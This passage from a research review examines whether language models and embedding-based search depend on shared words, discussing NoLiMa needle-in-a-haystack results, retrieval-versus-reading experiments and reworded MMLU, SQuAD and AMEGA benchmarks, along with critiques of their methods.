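| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 88.6 | 101.4 | 108.4 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 86.7 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

Accuracy fell most in the two collections where the edit distance grew most. This is weak evidence that the loss of shared words was the cause, because there are only five collections and edit distance also grows with sentence length. Some smaller models improved on the rewritten Fig-QA. The rewriting also changed some of the correct answers. In one case, the premise that a woman was Chanel's muse became the premise that she worked as a model for Chanel. Qwen's answer, that this doesn't make her Chanel's muse, was correct for the new premise but was scored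 as wrong.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests models on MNLI with the nouns deleted. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72 percent of its above-chance accuracy. The figure was lower for GPT-4o (56 percent), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (49), Grok 4.7 (43) and Mistral Large 3 (36). A person who couldn't see the nouns would often have to guess, so these models probably use other clues in the data, and RoBERTa may have learned more of them from MNLI's training examples. The experiment gives little evidence about shared words in particular, because deleting a noun removes its meaning along with any match.

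### Searching by vectors

A search engine that compares words will miss a passage that says "vocalists" if the query says "singers". Neural search avoids this problem in principle. An embedding model computes a vector for the query and each passage, and the program returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. But if shared words make vectors similar even when the meanings differ, a passage that repeats the query's words without answering it can still rank above one that does answer it.

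The triplet test of Rizwan and colleagues suggests that a search for a motorcycle parked inside a building might return a passage about one parked outside. The evidence is indirect, because a search engine compares a query with thousands of passages, most of them longer than a sentence.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to real search. Its 200 questions about research papers identified each paper only by its first author's surname or by two or three words from its title. The program had to find the relevant paragraphs among those of about 281 papers, but paragraphs seldom mention their own paper's title. Adding the title to the start of every paragraph before computing the vectors raised the share of relevant paragraphs that reached the top ten results from 30.6 to 50.3 percent. Answers from all five language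 models that read the results also improved.

The questions and the paragraphs stayed the same, so the added titles must have caused the gain. Adding titles resembles adding synonym lists for Spider-Syn, which also put the user's word where the system could match it. However, a title also describes a paper's topic, which could help even without a shared word. Adding reworded titles instead would show how much of the gain depends on the exact words.

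One could measure a search engine's preference for repeated words directly by giving it two passages of the same length and topic for each query. One passage would answer the query in different words, and the other would repeat the query's words without answering it. The test would count how often the search engine ranks the passage without the answer higher.

### A hidden fact with no matching words

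A common test for long documents hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. In the original version, about 90 percent of the question's words also occur in the needle. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overlap to 7 percent. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about Saxony, the state that Dresden is in, and so requires two steps.

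The benchmark has 58 pairs of questions and needles. The researchers joined short pieces of ten books into five long texts and removed sentences that contained words too similar to the question's or suggested another answer. They put each needle in 26 positions in each text, which gives 7,540 tests at every length. These are the percentages of right answers for some of the 12 models:

| Model | Short texts | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
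|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 85.4 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 67.7 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 13.7 |

The score for short texts uses each question's best result from three lengths of up to 1,000 tokens, so it is slightly too high. But GPT-4o still scores 28.4 points lower at 32,000 tokens than at 1,000.

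Length alone doesn't explain the losses. When the question named the Semper Opera House directly, Llama 3.3 70B got 98.5 percent right at 32,000 tokens. This control makes the question easier in two ways, because the model gets a matching word and also no longer has to know where the opera house is. A second control keeps the original question and adds four names to choose from, three from the irrelevant text and one from the needle:

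| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One step, with four names | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two steps | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two steps, with four names | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

The model still has to connect Dresden or Saxony with the opera house, but it can now find the four names by matching and check the text about each one. Guessing among four names can't explain scores this high. Llama had evidently learned the facts and could use them in a long text once it had a word to match.

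GPT-4o did worse on long texts when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence that contained the question's key word, such as "Dresden". The longest text on which it kept at least 85 percent of its short-text score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

Step-by-step reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 99.9 percent on short texts but 31.1 percent at 32,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues argue that attention has trouble picking out the needle among so many tokens when no literal match marks it. To support this, they kept the needle at fixed distances from the end of the text and varied only the total length. Accuracy on two-step questions still fell as the text got longer.

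### Finding the passage and reading it

When a system gives a wrong answer about a large collection of documents, it may have failed to find the right passage or failed to understand it. Banerjee and colleagues separated these failures with 50 questions about news articles, each requiring several facts from different articles. They gave language models either ten passages chosen by vector search from 609 articles, or every article needed to answer the question mixed with 20 irrelevant ones. GPT-5 answered 60 percent of the questions correctly with vector search and 86 percent when given the needed articles. Accuracy rose from 48 to 82 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44 to 78 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

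Much of the trouble therefore came from the search. Across all 2,255 questions, the top ten passages included at least one needed fact for 82 percent of questions but every needed fact for only 19 percent. The comparison makes the search look somewhat worse than it is, because the search had to choose from 609 articles and the model in the other condition read far fewer.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran newer models on part of NoLiMa, using needles about a character who is vegan or lactose intolerant. A one-step question asks who can't eat fish-based meals, and a two-step question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish made with cod. The table shows the number of right answers out of 16. A text of 100,000 characters has roughly 24,000 tokens, and one of a million characters has roughly 240,000.

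| Model | One step: 10,000 characters | One step: 100,000 | One step: 1 million | Two steps: 10,000 | Two steps: 100,000 | Two steps: 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | too long | 14 | 14 | too long |
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 15 | too long | 8 | 4 | too long |

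These questions are easier than the full benchmark. GPT-4o got 30 of 32 right at about 24,000 tokens, while its original scores were 81.6 percent at 16,000 tokens and 69.7 percent at 32,000. Across the study's 15 lengths, GPT-5 answered all 240 one-step questions and 235 of 240 two-step questions correctly, so it has almost no trouble finding these needles without a matching word. GLM-5.2, a 2026 model with downloadable weights, still gets much worse as the text gets longer. Gemini 3 Flash misses some two-step questions at every length, with no clear trend, so its errors probably have little to do with finding the needle.

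Vector search did badly on the two-step questions. To be sure of including the needle, it had to return about 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000, and more than 202,000 from a text of a million. Either way, the language model still has to read about a fifth of the text. The question about brandade and the sentence about a vegan are clearly connected once one thinks about it, but their vectors apparently aren't very similar.

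In another version, the text also includes a sentence saying that brandade is a fish dish, and the model has to cite every line it used. Unlike the sentence about the vegan, the added sentence repeats a word from the question. OpenAI's o3-mini cited the added sentence in 88.4 percent of cases and the sentence about the vegan in 54.9 percent, as one would expect from a model that finds sentences by shared words. GPT-4o cited the added sentence in only 20.9 percent of cases and the sentence about the vegan in 71.3 percent. It may have learned what brandade is in training and so not used the added sentence. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited both sentences in at least 95 percent of cases.

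### Reworded exam questions

General benchmarks often ask what a model knows, without giving it a text to search. Besides MMLU, Kostić and colleagues reworded two other benchmarks. SQuAD asks for a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA asks open questions about 20 medical cases, and a language model grades the answers against clinical guidelines. Llama 3.3 70B did the rewriting, either replacing words with synonyms or rearranging sentences. The table gives the average losses of the 23 models and the correlation between a model's size and its loss from synonyms:

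| Benchmark | Score | Loss from synonyms | Loss from rearranging | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | accuracy, out of 100 | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| SQuAD | word overlap with the right answer, out of 100 | 3.38 | 2.72 | −0.47 |
| AMEGA | points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | −0.67 |

The loss from synonyms was significant by McNemar's test for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and 21 on SQuAD, but only nine on AMEGA. On SQuAD, only answers that matched the reference exactly counted as correct.

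The correlations show no consistent effect of model size, and the one for MMLU depends partly on small models that had little accuracy to lose. Size made little difference among the 18 models that started above 60 percent on MMLU, which all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters lost 9.7 points, and the one with 235 billion lost 9.4.

Kostić and colleagues also conclude that model rankings are fragile, but the evidence for this is weaker. On MMLU, where synonyms did the most damage, the ranking hardly changed (Kendall's τ was 0.98). They point out that GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth to twelfth place on SQuAD, but the four models that overtook it finished at most half a point ahead on the score for similar meaning, which determines those ranks. With 1,000 questions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

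A more serious objection is that replacing words with synonyms can change what a question tests. In the MMLU question where "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", the wrong answers changed too, with "Expectancy-value" becoming "Anticipation-benefit". Nobody uses these names for the theories. The question asks which approach expresses the idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, so a good student could probably still choose the ladder, because a ladder also has an order. But the question now tests whether the student can recognize a theory under an unfamiliar name, and in law or medicine a change like this could easily make the right answer wrong.

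The prompt told Llama to keep specialized terms, but Llama didn't do so in this example. Kostić and colleagues don't report having human readers check whether the reworded questions still had the same answers. McNemar's test can't separate errors caused by faulty rewording from errors caused by the model's sensitivity to wording, because both produce the same kind of error.

GPT-OSS-120b fell from 86.1 to 76.4 percent on MMLU. By a rough calculation, spoiled questions could explain the whole drop if the new wording had made about 16 percent of the questions unanswerable and the model guessed on those. The calculation sets the drop equal to *v* × (86.1 − 25), where *v* is the share of spoiled questions and 25 is the percentage expected from guessing. If the new wording always led the model to a wrong answer, 11 percent would be enough. Both figures are plausible, since reviewers rejected 37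 percent of the machine-written paraphrases for Dr.Spider, although an older model wrote those. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the same calculation gives 24 percent. The two models answered the same questions, so spoiled questions alone probably can't explain all of the smaller model's loss.

The smaller losses on SQuAD fit the objection too, because the prompt there required Llama to leave the answer phrase in the passage unchanged. But SQuAD also gives the model a text to read, which could make it less sensitive to wording for other reasons.

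The reworded questions that Kostić and colleagues published could settle much of this. A program could separate the MMLU questions whose answer options changed from those where only the question did, and compare the losses. People who know each subject could then check a random sample of about 400 reworded questions without seeing the originals. If about 10 percent were spoiled, the sample would give the rate to within about 3 percentage points. Recalculating each model's loss on the sound questions would show how much of the 7.72 points comes from the models.
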